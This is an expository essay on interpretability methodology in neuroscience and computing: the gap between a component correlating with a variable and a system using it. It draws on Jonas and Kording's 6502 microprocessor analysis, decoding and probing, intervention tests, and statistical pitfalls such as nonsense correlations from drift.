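# Does a component that tracks a known variable show that the system uses it?

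## What is inferred when a component tracks a known variable?

Researchers can now record from hundreds or thousands of units at once, whether neurons in a brain, transistors in a computer chip or simulated neurons in an artificial neural network. That is too many traces to interpret by eye, so researchers often start by compressing the recording into a few summary signals, called components. They then look for a component that rises and falls with a quantity they already know, such as an animal's position, the force in a limb or the clock of a chip. When a component tracks this variable of interest, researchers often conclude that the system uses the variable.

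Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. Record many units while the system does something.
2. Reduce the recording to a few components.
3. Correlate each component with variables whose values are known.
4. Conclude that the system cares about the variables that match.

The wording of the last step comes from Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which observes that neuroscientists usually take a match as "an indication that the brain cares about these variables". Jonas and Kording had reason to doubt this inference, since the same steps applied to a simulated microprocessor had recovered its clock and read-write signal but taught them little about how it computes. The inference also depends heavily on what "cares about" means, and the phrase is loose.

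### From many units to a few components

This kind of compression is called dimensionality reduction. For example, suppose two hidden signals, a and b, drive four units. Signal a follows a lamp that is on (1) at odd moments and off (0) at even ones, while b climbs slowly from 0 to 2.

| | Moment 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal a (the lamp) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
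| Unit 1 = 2a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit 2 = a + b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Unit 3 = 3b | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Unit 4 = a + 2b | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

An analyst who records only the units has the last four rows, or 24 numbers. Each row is a weighted sum of the same two signals, so two rows of six numbers, plus two weights per unit, reproduce all four rows. The saving is small over six moments (20 numbers instead of 24) but large over a thousand (2,008 instead of 4,000). The analyst looks for two smaller matrices, W and H, whose product is as close as possible to the table of recordings, X. The rows of H are the components over time, and W holds the weights that connect them to the units. Real recordings contain noise, so the fit is approximate.

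The recording alone does not determine which components to use. If c stands for a + b, then c and b reproduce the table as exactly as a and b do: unit 1 is 2c − 2b, unit 2 is c, unit 3 is still 3b, and unit 4 is c + b. Each method therefore adds its own rule for choosing components. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Jonas and Kording used, allows no negative numbers, so the −2 in unit 1 rules out c and b. Principal component analysis starts with the weighted sum that accounts for the most variation in the recording, then takes the one that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Independent component analysis looks for components that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. The choice of components affects how closely one matches the lamp, which has a correlation of 1 with a but only about 0.52 with c.

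The analysis so far used the lamp's record only after the components had been found. Decoding uses it from the start. The analyst supplies the lamp's record together with the units' activity, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights that best predict the lamp (here, half of unit 1's activity is enough). Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, describe this as ordinary regression when the variable is continuous, like position, and as classification when it is discrete, like a choice. People who study artificial networks call the same kind of model a probe. It is a simple model, usually linear, that they train to predict a variable from the network's internal activity.

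A decoder with enough adjustable weights can fit its training data even if the activity contains no information about the variable, so researchers have to test it on new data. New responses to the same stimuli may not be enough. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) describes a decoder trained on brain responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog. Tested on new responses to those two pictures, it should succeed even with activity from the retina, because any two different pictures stimulate the retina differently. To argue that a brain region separates cats from dogs, a researcher has to test the decoder on responses to pictures of other cats and dogs.

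A component match and a successful decoder are different evidence. A match means that a method with no access to the variable produced a component resembling it, whereas a decoder can recover a variable that accounts for hardly any of the activity.

### A rat's position and a cat's balance

Jonas and Kording cite two works as examples of components that relate to variables of interest. One concerns the hippocampus, a part of the temporal lobe involved in long-term memory. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire only when a rat is at particular locations, and a researcher who records enough of them can work out where the animal is. Electrodes in the hippocampus also pick up the local field potential, a signal that sums the activity of thousands of neurons. While the rat explores, this signal oscillates between 5 and 10 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. According to NYU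 Langone Health's *Theta Rhythms Encode Position as Precisely as Single Place Cell Neurons* (2014), neuroscientists had assumed that information about position averages away because the field mixes so many cells tuned to so many places, which is what happens at any single recording site.

Agarwal, Stevenson and colleagues (2014), in *Spatially distributed local fields in the hippocampus encode rat position*, asked whether position could still be read from the differences between recording sites. They recorded from three rats with 32- or 64-site electrodes, and from one animal with two 256-channel probes, while the rats ran along a track or through a maze for water, or chased scattered food on an open platform. They then removed the oscillation common to all sites and kept how each site differed from it in strength and timing.

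Agarwal and colleagues used both approaches on the same kind of signal. They trained a linear decoder on 90% of the data to predict position and tested it on the remaining 10%, rotating the held-out portion ten times. They did this with 85 neurons and again with 63 field channels, and concluded that the theta rhythm can encode position as robustly as populations of spiking neurons. Separately, they ran independent component analysis on the field without supplying the rat's position, then averaged each component's activity over short stretches of track. In one 64-site recording, 22 components were active at particular places, while the others included electrical artefacts.

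Principal components that account for very little of the variation in the field can still carry information about position. The first ten components accounted for more than 99% of the variation, yet the decoder continued to improve as Agarwal and colleagues added more. An analyst who kept only the largest components would have discarded some of the information about position.

This is good evidence that the field contains information about position, at least while the rat is moving. The main analysis left out the periods when the rat was nearly still, about half the data; including more of them made the decoding worse but did not change the overall result. The decoding is much weaker evidence that the hippocampus uses the field, because the researchers did not alter the field to see whether the rat behaved differently. Since the field sums the activity of many neurons, its relation to position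 could be a by-product, meaning activity that tracks a variable but has no effect on the behaviour under study. In one of their simulations, for example, 10,000 place-tuned units contribute to the signals at 64 virtual electrodes, but those signals have no influence on the units.

The other example draws a stronger conclusion. Ting and McKay (2007), in *Neuromechanics of muscle synergies for posture and movement*, reviewed research on muscle synergies. They define a synergy as a fixed pattern of relative activation across several muscles, presumably scaled up or down by a single neural command. Several synergies add together to produce a movement. In the terms used above, the muscles are the units, each synergy is a column of W, and its command is a row of H.

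When something disturbs the balance of a standing person or animal, the activity of each muscle synergy depends on the direction in which the body's centre of mass moves. In cats, it also correlates with the direction of the force that the hind leg produces. *Functional muscle synergies constrain force production during postural tasks* (McKay and Ting, 2007) reports that five synergies were enough to characterise both the muscle activity and the forces in cats standing in several postures.

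Based on this and related findings, Ting and McKay propose that the nervous system uses synergies to translate goals such as staying upright into detailed commands to muscles, perhaps so that higher centres need to handle only a few whole-body variables. A dissertation from the same year, *Robust muscle synergies for postural control* (2007), infers use from a match in one sentence: each synergy produced a specific stabilising force, "suggesting that muscle synergies control task-level variables".

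The review's evidence goes beyond correlations. The same set of synergies accounted for cats' responses when their posture changed, and synergies for locomotion largely persisted after experimenters had cut off sensory input. This is evidence against the idea that synergies merely reflect the state of the reflexes in one task. But stable patterns can have other causes. The review's notes mention a study by Kurtzer and colleagues in which two synergies were enough to explain the preferred directions of muscles in a monkey's forelimb, but a rule that minimises total muscle activity could produce the same pattern. If so, muscles can vary together in an orderly way without the nervous system commanding any synergy.

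A study by Gentner and Classen, also in the review's notes, comes closer to testing the nervous system. They needed eight components to approximate the finger movements they produced by moving people's hands passively, but only four for the movements they evoked by magnetic stimulation of the brain. The hand can evidently move in more ways than the stimulated brain makes it move, so the reduction seems to come from neural control and not just from the mechanics of the hand. But this shows only that neural control narrows the range of movement, not which variables it uses.

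McKay and Ting's earlier analysis had related muscle activity to force, but they wrote that they "could not demonstrate that this relationship was biomechanically causal". They then used a detailed model of the cat's hind leg to check that the synergies could produce the forces in question. The earlier analysis had assumed that each synergy's force turns with the leg as posture changes, and they found this assumption mechanically sound. This strengthens the evidence for the link from muscles to force, but a model of a leg cannot establish whether the nervous system uses the synergies.

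### Four claims

"The system cares about this variable" can mean at least four things:

- A component matches the variable: the two correlate in the recording.
- Information about the variable is present: a decoder can predict it from the activity, on data outside the training set, better than chance.
- The system uses the information: a change in how the activity encodes the variable changes later processing in the way the variable predicts.
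- Knowing this explains the computation: it tells us how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs.

The evidence for a match is a correlation that stands out from those with other components and other variables, and that recurs in a new recording or another animal. Such a match also implies that information about the variable is present. But information can be present without a match, as in the last 1% of the field potential.

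Decoding a variable from a component's activity on fresh data is the natural evidence that the component carries information about it. If the decoder is linear, Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, a later neuron with connections to enough of the same units could also recover the variable, since the decoder only computes a weighted sum. This does not show that any neuron does so. Glaser and colleagues give the example of somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch and the sense of the body. Information about a movement may reach it before the movement starts, because motor cortex sends it a copy of the command. A decoder could then predict the movement from a region that does not produce it. Some researchers nevertheless treat decodability as strong evidence of what activity represents, a principle known as the decoder's dictum. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a stricter standard, under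 which activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

To show use, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to internal activity made to see its effects. Ablation removes a unit, a region or a direction (a weighted combination of units), or holds it fixed. For example, Jonas and Kording ablated transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on. Patching replaces a system's activity on one input with activity recorded on another, to see whether the output changes accordingly.

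The four-unit example shows why use must be tested separately from tracking. If a fifth unit outputs twice unit 2 minus unit 1, its output is 2(a + b) − 2a, or 2b. Both inputs vary with the lamp, and a decoder could recover the lamp's state from them perfectly, but the lamp's contributions cancel and so don't affect the fifth unit. Ablating the lamp's direction, by subtracting a's contribution from all four units, leaves the output unchanged. So does patching the activity from moment 2, when the lamp is off, into moment 1, when the lamp is on and b is the same.

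By contrast, ablating unit 1 alone changes the output to 2a + 2b, which now follows the lamp. A researcher who ran only this test might report that the fifth unit uses information about the lamp, when the intact system discards it. The definition of use therefore refers to a change in how the activity encodes the variable, which is a better test than damage to a unit that carries the variable.

Explanation requires still more. Jonas and Kording describe one demanding standard, on which we understand a part of a system when we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Interventions can establish that the fifth unit uses b, but that alone doesn't show how it obtains b, since unit 1 carries only the lamp and unit 2 carries a mixture. The fifth unit obtains b through the subtraction. Someone who knows this can predict the output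 for values of a and b that never occurred in the recording, as well as the effect of losing unit 1.

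## What did the analysis of a microprocessor find?

Neuroscientists who find a component that tracks a variable usually have no independent account of how the brain computes, so they may not be able to tell a wrong inference from a right one. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers need data to learn whether an analysis method is useful, but need a tested method to learn whether the data are useful. He and Kording tried to get around this by studying the processor from an old games console. People designed it at every level, from the transistors to the software, so anyone can compare a method's results with what the chip does.

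### The chip and its control signals

The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used the MOS 6502 microprocessor, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical chip, the 6507. A group called Visual6502 photographed the silicon of several chips under a microscope and traced the wiring between 3,510 transistors. A simulator based on this wiring computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run commercial games.

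Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". A fourth game, Asteroids, did not reliably produce a picture. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran too slowly, at 1,000 clock cycles per second, and had no joystick hardware.

The chip runs a program one instruction at a time. It fetches each instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that enable or disable other parts of the chip. When the instruction is to add two numbers, for example, the signals connect two registers (small stores that hold one byte each) to the arithmetic logic unit, which computes the sum. Jonas and Kording hoped that a good method would at least point towards a description like this, with registers and adders at one level and the logic gates and transistors that make them up at the levels below.

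Two control signals coordinate this process. The first is the clock, which alternates between high and low at a steady rate. Transistors take time to switch, so circuits across the chip pass on their values only at fixed points in the clock's cycle, which prevents them from passing on a value before it is ready. The 6502 uses a two-phase clock, which has two such signals, one high while the other is low, so that one set of circuits can hold its values steady while the next set takes them in. The other control signal, the read-write line, determines whether the processor reads a value from memory (when the line is high) or writes one to it (when the line is low).

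### Six components and 25 known signals

For each game, Jonas and Kording put the states of all 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 timesteps into a table, X, of 351 million numbers. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce X to six components, described by two smaller tables. W contains the weights and has 3,510 rows and six columns. H contains the components over time and has six rows and 100,000 columns. Together, W and H have about 621,000 numbers.

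The method looks for the W and H that minimise ‖WH − X‖², the sum of the squared differences between the approximation and the recording. No entry in W or H may be negative, so components can add to one another but cannot cancel out. The algorithm starts from a rough guess and adjusts the entries step by step to reduce this sum. It has no access to the clock or any other named signal.

The names came in afterwards. Jonas and Kording correlated each of the six components with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew, or 150 correlations for one game. They illustrate the results with Space Invaders:

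| Component | Signal it tracks | What the signal does |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | CLK0 | Clock |
| Dimension 4 | CLK1OUT | Clock, in the opposite phase |
| Dimension 0 | RW | Switches between reading and writing memory |

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" accepts that the transistors' activity encodes these variables, but argues that the result "does not lead to an overly important insight" into how the processor processes information. It compares the result to a dispute in neuroscience over whether synchronised firing is central to information processing or an irrelevant by-product.

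The usual conclusion, that the system uses the variable, would have been correct here. The processor would stop working properly without its clock and read-write line. But Jonas and Kording knew this from the chip's design, not from the correlations. A wire that carried a copy of the clock to an unused pin would have correlated with dimension 1 just as well. The match also didn't show what the chip was adding, storing or comparing, since the clock alternates in the same way whatever program is running.

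In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording remarked that the clock and read-write signals are so global that cheaper methods than recording every transistor could probably have revealed them. They left this remark out of the published version, although it bears on the main belief they were challenging, that neuroscience's biggest problem is a lack of data.

### How far did the researchers' choices shape the result?

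Jonas and Kording chose six components "by hand" because six gave the most interpretable results, and then chose particularly interpretable correlations to show. Both choices favour matches between components and known signals. They probably made little difference to the match with the clock, which affects so much of the chip that most ways of dividing up the activity should pick it up. But a signal confined to a few dozen transistors could have its own component in one analysis and be part of a larger component in another.

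Even with the number of components fixed, the factorisation need not be unique. In the four-unit example from the previous section, the ban on negative numbers ruled out replacing a (the lamp) with c = a + b, but only because of unit 1. If the analyst had not recorded that unit, the remaining three would be a + b, 3b and a + 2b, which can also be written as c, 3b and c + b. The pair a and b and the pair c and b would then both reproduce the recording exactly without negative numbers, but only the first pair contains the lamp's own signal. The three units give no reason to prefer either pair, so which one the analyst finds may depend on the starting guess.

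The ban on negative numbers may also be why the clock took up two components. If some transistors are on in one phase and others in the opposite phase, a single component with non-negative weights can't rise for the first group while it falls for the second. Principal component analysis, which subtracts each unit's average and allows negative weights, could describe both groups with one component. Any signal that turns some transistors on as it turns others off could take up two non-negative components, so finding two is weak evidence about how the clock works. Jonas and Kording nevertheless found it "quite interesting" that components matched both the rise and the fall of the clock, since the chip has a two-phase clock.

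The most serious restriction was that the recording covered only the start of each game. Jonas and Kording say that they "just simulated booting" and that many aspects of the chip's computation therefore could not appear in the components. A circuit that the start-up code never uses cannot contribute to any component, even if it is important once the game is running.

They also point out that the method captures only linear relations, while transistors, like neurons, depend on one another in nonlinear ways. An AND gate, for example, is on only when both inputs are on. A weighted sum that gives 0 whenever only one input is on also gives 0 when both are on, so it cannot reproduce the gate. Slides for a talk on the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, describe the component analysis as "finds something" and suggest that it might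 work with far more distinct states, far more data and nonlinear dimensionality reduction.

### Transistors that track the brightness of a pixel

The clock analysis found signals that the chip uses. A simpler analysis of single transistors produced matches that would have misled anyone who did not know the chip's design.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots how often it fires against a property of the stimulus or the behaviour. Jonas and Kording did the same with transistors. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", added up a transistor's spikes over the previous 100 timesteps, and plotted this rate against the luminance (brightness) of the most recently displayed pixel. They used the game Space Invaders because it sampled luminance values most evenly. A few transistors were strongly tuned to luminance. Some had a single peak at one brightness,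 like many neurons in sensory areas, while others had more complicated curves.

Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors and say that none is directly related to the pixel's luminance. Any effect they have on the picture passes through a long and highly nonlinear chain of other operations. The tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. For example, if a routine that clears the screen happened to use one transistor heavily, that transistor would be active whenever the screen was dark, even if its function was to help add numbers.

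This explanation is only probable, since Jonas and Kording did not test it by holding the stage of the game constant. Running another program on the chip would also test it, because tuning that comes from the stages of Space Invaders should then change or disappear. The slides suggest something similar, which is running many programs and relating the transistors' activity to the instructions instead of the picture.

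So the analysis found strong correlations both with a signal that the chip uses (the clock) and with a variable that the tuned transistors do not directly control (pixel brightness). A researcher could not have told which was which from the recordings alone. Jonas and Kording note that the same problem arises in brains, where a neuron may show tuning because it performs a calculation, or because it comes before or after the neurons that do.

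Jonas and Kording also averaged transistor switching over small areas of the chip, to imitate a local field potential. The averages oscillated, as they do in brains, with different rhythms in different regions. Neuroscientists have taken such rhythms as clues to local computation and to communication between regions. In the chip, the rhythms may reflect repeated activity, but Jonas and Kording call their particular frequencies and locations epiphenomena, side effects of the computation that reveal little about the flow of information.

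The analysis also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of later activity in another. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But in the game Pitfall, it found no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although that influence certainly exists.

### Is a processor a fair test?

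The work drew strong reactions before a journal published it. In 2016, Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that when Jonas presented it at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier. Others told him he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

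Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain can respond differently to the same situation, has spare circuits that take over when others fail, and changes its connections whenever it learns. A processor does none of these things, and its software is separate from its hardware. Evolution has also specialised the brain for particular tasks, such as spotting an angry face.

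Jonas and Kording acknowledge many of these differences and advise caution in generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves deterministically, and every part of it can be observed in the simulation. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

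Their reply is mostly convincing about the inference from a match to use. Random variation makes correlations noisier, spare circuits make damage harder to interpret, and learning can make a match temporary, but none of this makes a match better evidence that the brain uses a variable. Specialisation is an exception, because if evolution has shaped a region to handle faces, a component there that tracks faces is more likely to reflect the region's function than a transistor tuned to pixel brightness is to reflect the transistor's. Jonas and Kording partly concede this, saying that tuning curves are arguably more justified in brains, which are more strongly modular, though they add that the modularity may be an illusion.

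Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* reported another argument from Sejnowski in January 2017. He proposed the converse experiment of analysing a brain with a logic analyser, which engineers use to record the digital signals in a circuit. It works very well on chips but would fail completely on a brain, because a brain is not a digital chip. A method that works on one kind of system can therefore be useless on another.

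This is a fair answer to Jonas and Kording's rhetorical question of how methods that cannot handle a simple processor could work on our own brains. It is a weaker defense of inferring that a system uses a variable because a component matches it, since that reasoning is not designed for one kind of hardware. If a match can mislead in a chip, someone who relies on a match in a brain needs a reason to think that brains are different in the relevant way. The chip analysis cannot show how often such matches mislead in brains.

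The straw man objection is that competent neuroscientists would use the methods more carefully. Jonas and Kording describe their work as a check of "the naïve use" of these approaches, and they agree that newer methods may do better. But they chose tools that graduate students learn as standard, and the dissertation on muscle synergies quoted in the previous section does infer control from a match.

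Jonas and Kording and their critics largely agree that a better choice of task might also have helped. The component analysis needs a more varied task, so that more of the chip's circuits show up in the recording, but experiments that disable single transistors need a less varied one, ideally a program that repeats one operation, so that a failure points to a particular function. Jonas and Kording defend the games as the equivalent of natural behaviour and note that neuroscientists cannot run custom code on an animal. Using games makes the test realistic, but it also means that the poor results partly reflect the experiment and not only the analysis.

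Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording grouped the transistors in one region of the 6502 by their wiring. They presented it as a success that the groups matched types a computer architect would recognise, including "clocked" transistors that hold a digital state. In 2017 they reprinted the result but judged it by a higher standard, calling it "superficially impressive" and saying that it came nowhere near an understanding of how the processor works.

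### Responses and later tests

Several later works accept the conclusion about the methods. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) asks whether a tinnitus researcher could understand a microprocessor. It notes that the results looked strikingly like familiar findings from neuroscience and psychology, although none of the methods showed how the chip works. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) treats the experiments on single transistors as a test of what researchers can learn by disturbing one element at a time.

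Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools but prefers to test them on artificial neural networks rather than a simulated chip. These networks are just as open to inspection, and they resemble brains more closely, since their units take weighted sums of many inputs and acquire their connections through learning.

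Lindsay's other argument is more awkward for Jonas and Kording, who value the processor because they know how it works. She warns that people who know the right answer in advance may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them there. The clock result is open to this criticism. The factorisation produced six unlabelled traces, and the labels came from a list of 25 signals that people who understood the chip had supplied. Without the list, an analyst would have seen that some components alternated regularly, but could not have told from this that one of them was a clock.

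Lindsay proposes instead to test a tool on a network that nobody yet understands. The researcher uses the tool to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then tests that hypothesis with a new experiment. The tool passes if the network behaves as predicted. For a component that matches a known variable, the researcher would predict what happens when the component is changed, and then check. Jonas and Kording did not try this with the clock or the read-write signal.

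*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the problem with the 6502 study was its lack of a prior theory of which structures perform which computational roles, and that more data would not have supplied one. Jonas and Kording had said something similar themselves, that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. With such a theory, researchers can test whether a circuit adds instead of asking what a component resembles. But nobody has a comparable theory for most of the brain.

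Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) return to the chip most directly in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They supplied correct explanations and deliberately broken ones, then tested which of more than thirty scores could distinguish the two. They did not try to discover how the 6502 works from its activity. For the chip, the detailed level was a simulation of the transistors. One explanation described it as a network of logic gates, and another in terms of its instruction set, the commands available to a programmer. The benchmark covers ten systems, including a gas, a network of genes and a small artificial network.

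One of the scores was probing accuracy, which measures whether the variables in an explanation can be decoded from the system's internal states. Others measured the similarity of the outputs or of the overall activity. The causal scores used interventions. For example, a researcher could set a register to 5 in the instruction-level model and set the corresponding transistors to the pattern for 5. If the next instruction adds 1, both simulations should produce 6. Méloux and colleagues propose a causal score called the Causal Abstraction Error, which is the average mismatch over many such interventions.

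Across the benchmark, some causal scores reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, but no non-causal score did. Probing accuracy was unreliable, which fits the distinction between information that is present in a system and information that the system uses. Méloux and colleagues also ran six smaller experiments in which no non-causal score consistently succeeded. These are weaker evidence because they designed the broken explanations to look like the correct ones in ordinary observation, or to fail only under particular interventions, so they expected non-causal scores to do poorly.

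The score also includes a check that disturbs the parts left out of an explanation to confirm that they have no effect. This check mattered in some of the smaller experiments, but it had nothing to disturb in the 6502 because the explanations of the chip left out no variables. The chip results therefore support testing by intervention in general, but not this additional check.

None of this solves the problem that Jonas and Kording posed. To use the Causal Abstraction Error, someone must first propose an explanation and specify which transistors correspond to which parts of the explanation, and a contrived enough correspondence might still pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest using the score to guide an automatic search for explanations, but leave that to future work.

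## When does the method itself produce the match?

The 6502's clock matched a component because the clock drives the chip's transistors. A match can also appear without such a connection, because of how the signals vary over time or how the analyst searched for it. As a control, researchers remove the connection they are looking for from the data, repeat the analysis, and see whether they still get a match.

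### Slow signals and many comparisons

Over an hour of recording, an electrode may shift, an animal may tire, and a neuron's firing rate may slowly rise or fall. Two drifting signals often correlate even if they are unrelated, because each makes only a few large movements, which can easily line up. The statistician Udny Yule called these "nonsense correlations" in 1926. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a mouse that sees stimuli mostly on the left for the first 100 trials of an experiment. If the electrode then drifts and loses a neuron, standard statistics will indicate a strong relation between that neuron and the side of the stimulus.

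A simple model shows how large the problem can be. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fraction a of the previous value plus fresh noise. The fraction a is also the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring values. At 0 the series is pure noise, and close to 1 it drifts. Suppose that a second, independent series has lag-one autocorrelation b, and that we correlate the two over N moments. The result will be zero on average, but its variance is approximately 1/N times a sum over every lag k, positive and negative, of the two autocorrelations at that lag multiplied together. These are a^|k| and b^|k|, so the sum is 1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + ...), which gives

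Var(r) ≈ (1/N) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab).

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this correction to a 1935 paper by Bartlett and writes it as an effective sample size, N(1 − ab)/(1 + ab). With N = 1,000 and a = b = 0.99, the effective sample size is about 10. The standard deviation of r is then about 0.32, ten times the 0.03 for 1,000 independent samples. An ordinary test at the 5% level treats any correlation beyond about ±0.06 as significant, so about 85% of unrelated pairs would appear significantly correlated. Keeping the false positive rate at 5% would require a threshold of about ±0.6.

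Suppose the analyst makes 150 comparisons, as Jonas and Kording did for each game with their six components and 25 signals. If no component is related to any signal, a valid test at the 5% level still produces 7.5 matches on average. With series as slow as those above, the ordinary test produces almost 130. The Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy for many comparisons, divides the 5% by 150, but this raises the ordinary test's correlation threshold only to about 0.11 and leaves about 110 false matches. With the effective sample size of 10, the corrected threshold would be roughly 0.9.

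More data helps only if the series keep returning to an average level. When a and b equal 1, the series are random walks, which have no such level. Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, cite a calculation that puts the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks at about 0.24, a standard deviation of almost 0.5. This spread does not shrink as the walks get longer, but the ordinary significance threshold does, so collecting more samples makes a false positive more likely (*History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships*, 2024).

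These errors are easy to reproduce with real recordings. Afyouni and colleagues correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. The two people were resting in separate scans, so about six correlations should have been significant by chance, but 40 were. Correcting for autocorrelation reduced the number to three.

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) compared the firing rates of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recordings. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, and for 34.7% after a Bonferroni correction. Only 4.9% correlated with a list of random numbers, so the spurious correlations were specific to signals that drift. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the prices, the percentage of correlated neurons fell sharply.

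Testing on held-out data does not solve the problem either. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials, along with a behavioural variable that he generated independently. In one version the variable switched between two values in blocks of 50 to 70 trials, and in the other it drifted like the neurons. He then tried to predict the variable from the neurons. Any apparent relation was false:

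| How Harris tested for a relation | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction of randomly chosen held-out trials | 100% | 100% |
| Prediction of held-out blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Prediction of later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

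Held-out trials fail as a check because they are too similar to the training trials. If trial 80 is in the training set and trial 81 is in the test set, the neural activity and the variable will each be nearly the same on both trials. So a decoder's success on held-out trials does not always show that the neurons carry information about the variable, at least when the data come from one continuous recording. Harris argues that a correlation between two time series is a relation across repeats of an experiment, not across moments within one.

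This is less of a worry for the rats whose position Agarwal and colleagues decoded from the theta rhythm. A rat running along a track visits the same places repeatedly, so a slow drift in the electrodes cannot match its movement back and forth.

### Controls for drift

The best control is possible when the experimenter generates the variable at random. Suppose a computer determines when the stimuli switch from left to right. The researcher can use the same rule to generate a thousand other sequences that the animal never experienced, and try to predict each one from the recorded activity. If the real sequence is easier to predict than 95% of these "pseudosessions", the relation is significant at the 5% level. Drift in the neurons does not matter, because it helps to predict the false sequences as much as the real one. Harris says this is the only one of his methods that can show causation,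 since nothing else could have influenced a sequence that the computer generated at random. The method can show that the variable affects the activity, but not that the activity affects anything further.

Researchers cannot generate an animal's running speed or choices at random. If they have at least five sessions recorded under the same conditions, they can instead test whether activity predicts behaviour from its own session better than behaviour from other sessions. Meijer's version of this control, which used prices from other dates, reduced the share of significant neurons to 5.6%. This control does not rule out a common cause. If both the recordings and the animal's performance get worse from one session to the next, activity and behaviour will correlate across sessions.

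With a single session, researchers can use the linear shift test. They compare the middle part of one series with the simultaneous part of the other, then slide the second series earlier and later. If the two series are related, the match should be best when they are aligned. The test is valid if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over the session. The test brought Meijer's figure down to 4.2%.

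Controls that look similar can fail badly. Shuffling the individual prices destroys their drift, which makes the comparison with the real prices unfair. With this control, 41.5% of Meijer's neurons still passed. Harris also found many false positives when he moved the end of a series to the beginning instead of discarding it, because this creates a sudden jump where the two ends meet.

Another approach is to remove the drift first. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) does this by replacing each value with its change since the previous one, which turns a random walk back into independent noise. But neurons do not drift so simply, and they can disappear from a recording. When Harris fitted a first-order autoregressive model to his simulated neurons and analysed the residuals, some of the slow trends and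 false positives remained.

False matches also tend to come in groups. Haas, Goswami and von Luxburg (2022), in *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction*, simulated weather-like data in which only nearby places were related, and linked the places whose records correlated most strongly. By chance, some distant places appeared to be connected, and their neighbours often did too, because neighbouring places had similar records. For the same reason, a component that matches several closely related variables has not passed several independent tests.

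The clock drives the processor's transistors and alternates continually instead of drifting, so the component's match with it is not a nonsense correlation. The linear shift test would probably still miss the match. If we slide the clock by one full cycle, it lines up with the component as well as it did before, so the true alignment does not stand out. Failing a control therefore does not prove that a match is false.

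The transistors that seemed tuned to pixel brightness are a more doubtful case. If the game passed through only a few stages during the recording, there were only a few independent tests of whether a transistor's activity varied with screen brightness, however many timesteps the simulator recorded.

### Waves from smooth data

Drift can also affect the components themselves, before anyone compares them with a variable. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that this method can produce wave-like components from signals that do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording write in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) that the signals only need to be smooth in time or space, or shifted copies of one another.

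The mathematics is fairly simple. Let c(k) be the covariance between activity at two moments, and suppose it depends only on the gap k between them. Principal component analysis looks for patterns over time that keep their shape when we replace the value at each moment with a sum of the values at all moments, weighted by c. A wave has this property:

Σ c(k) cos(ω(t − k)) = λ cos(ωt), where λ = Σ c(k) cos(ωk).

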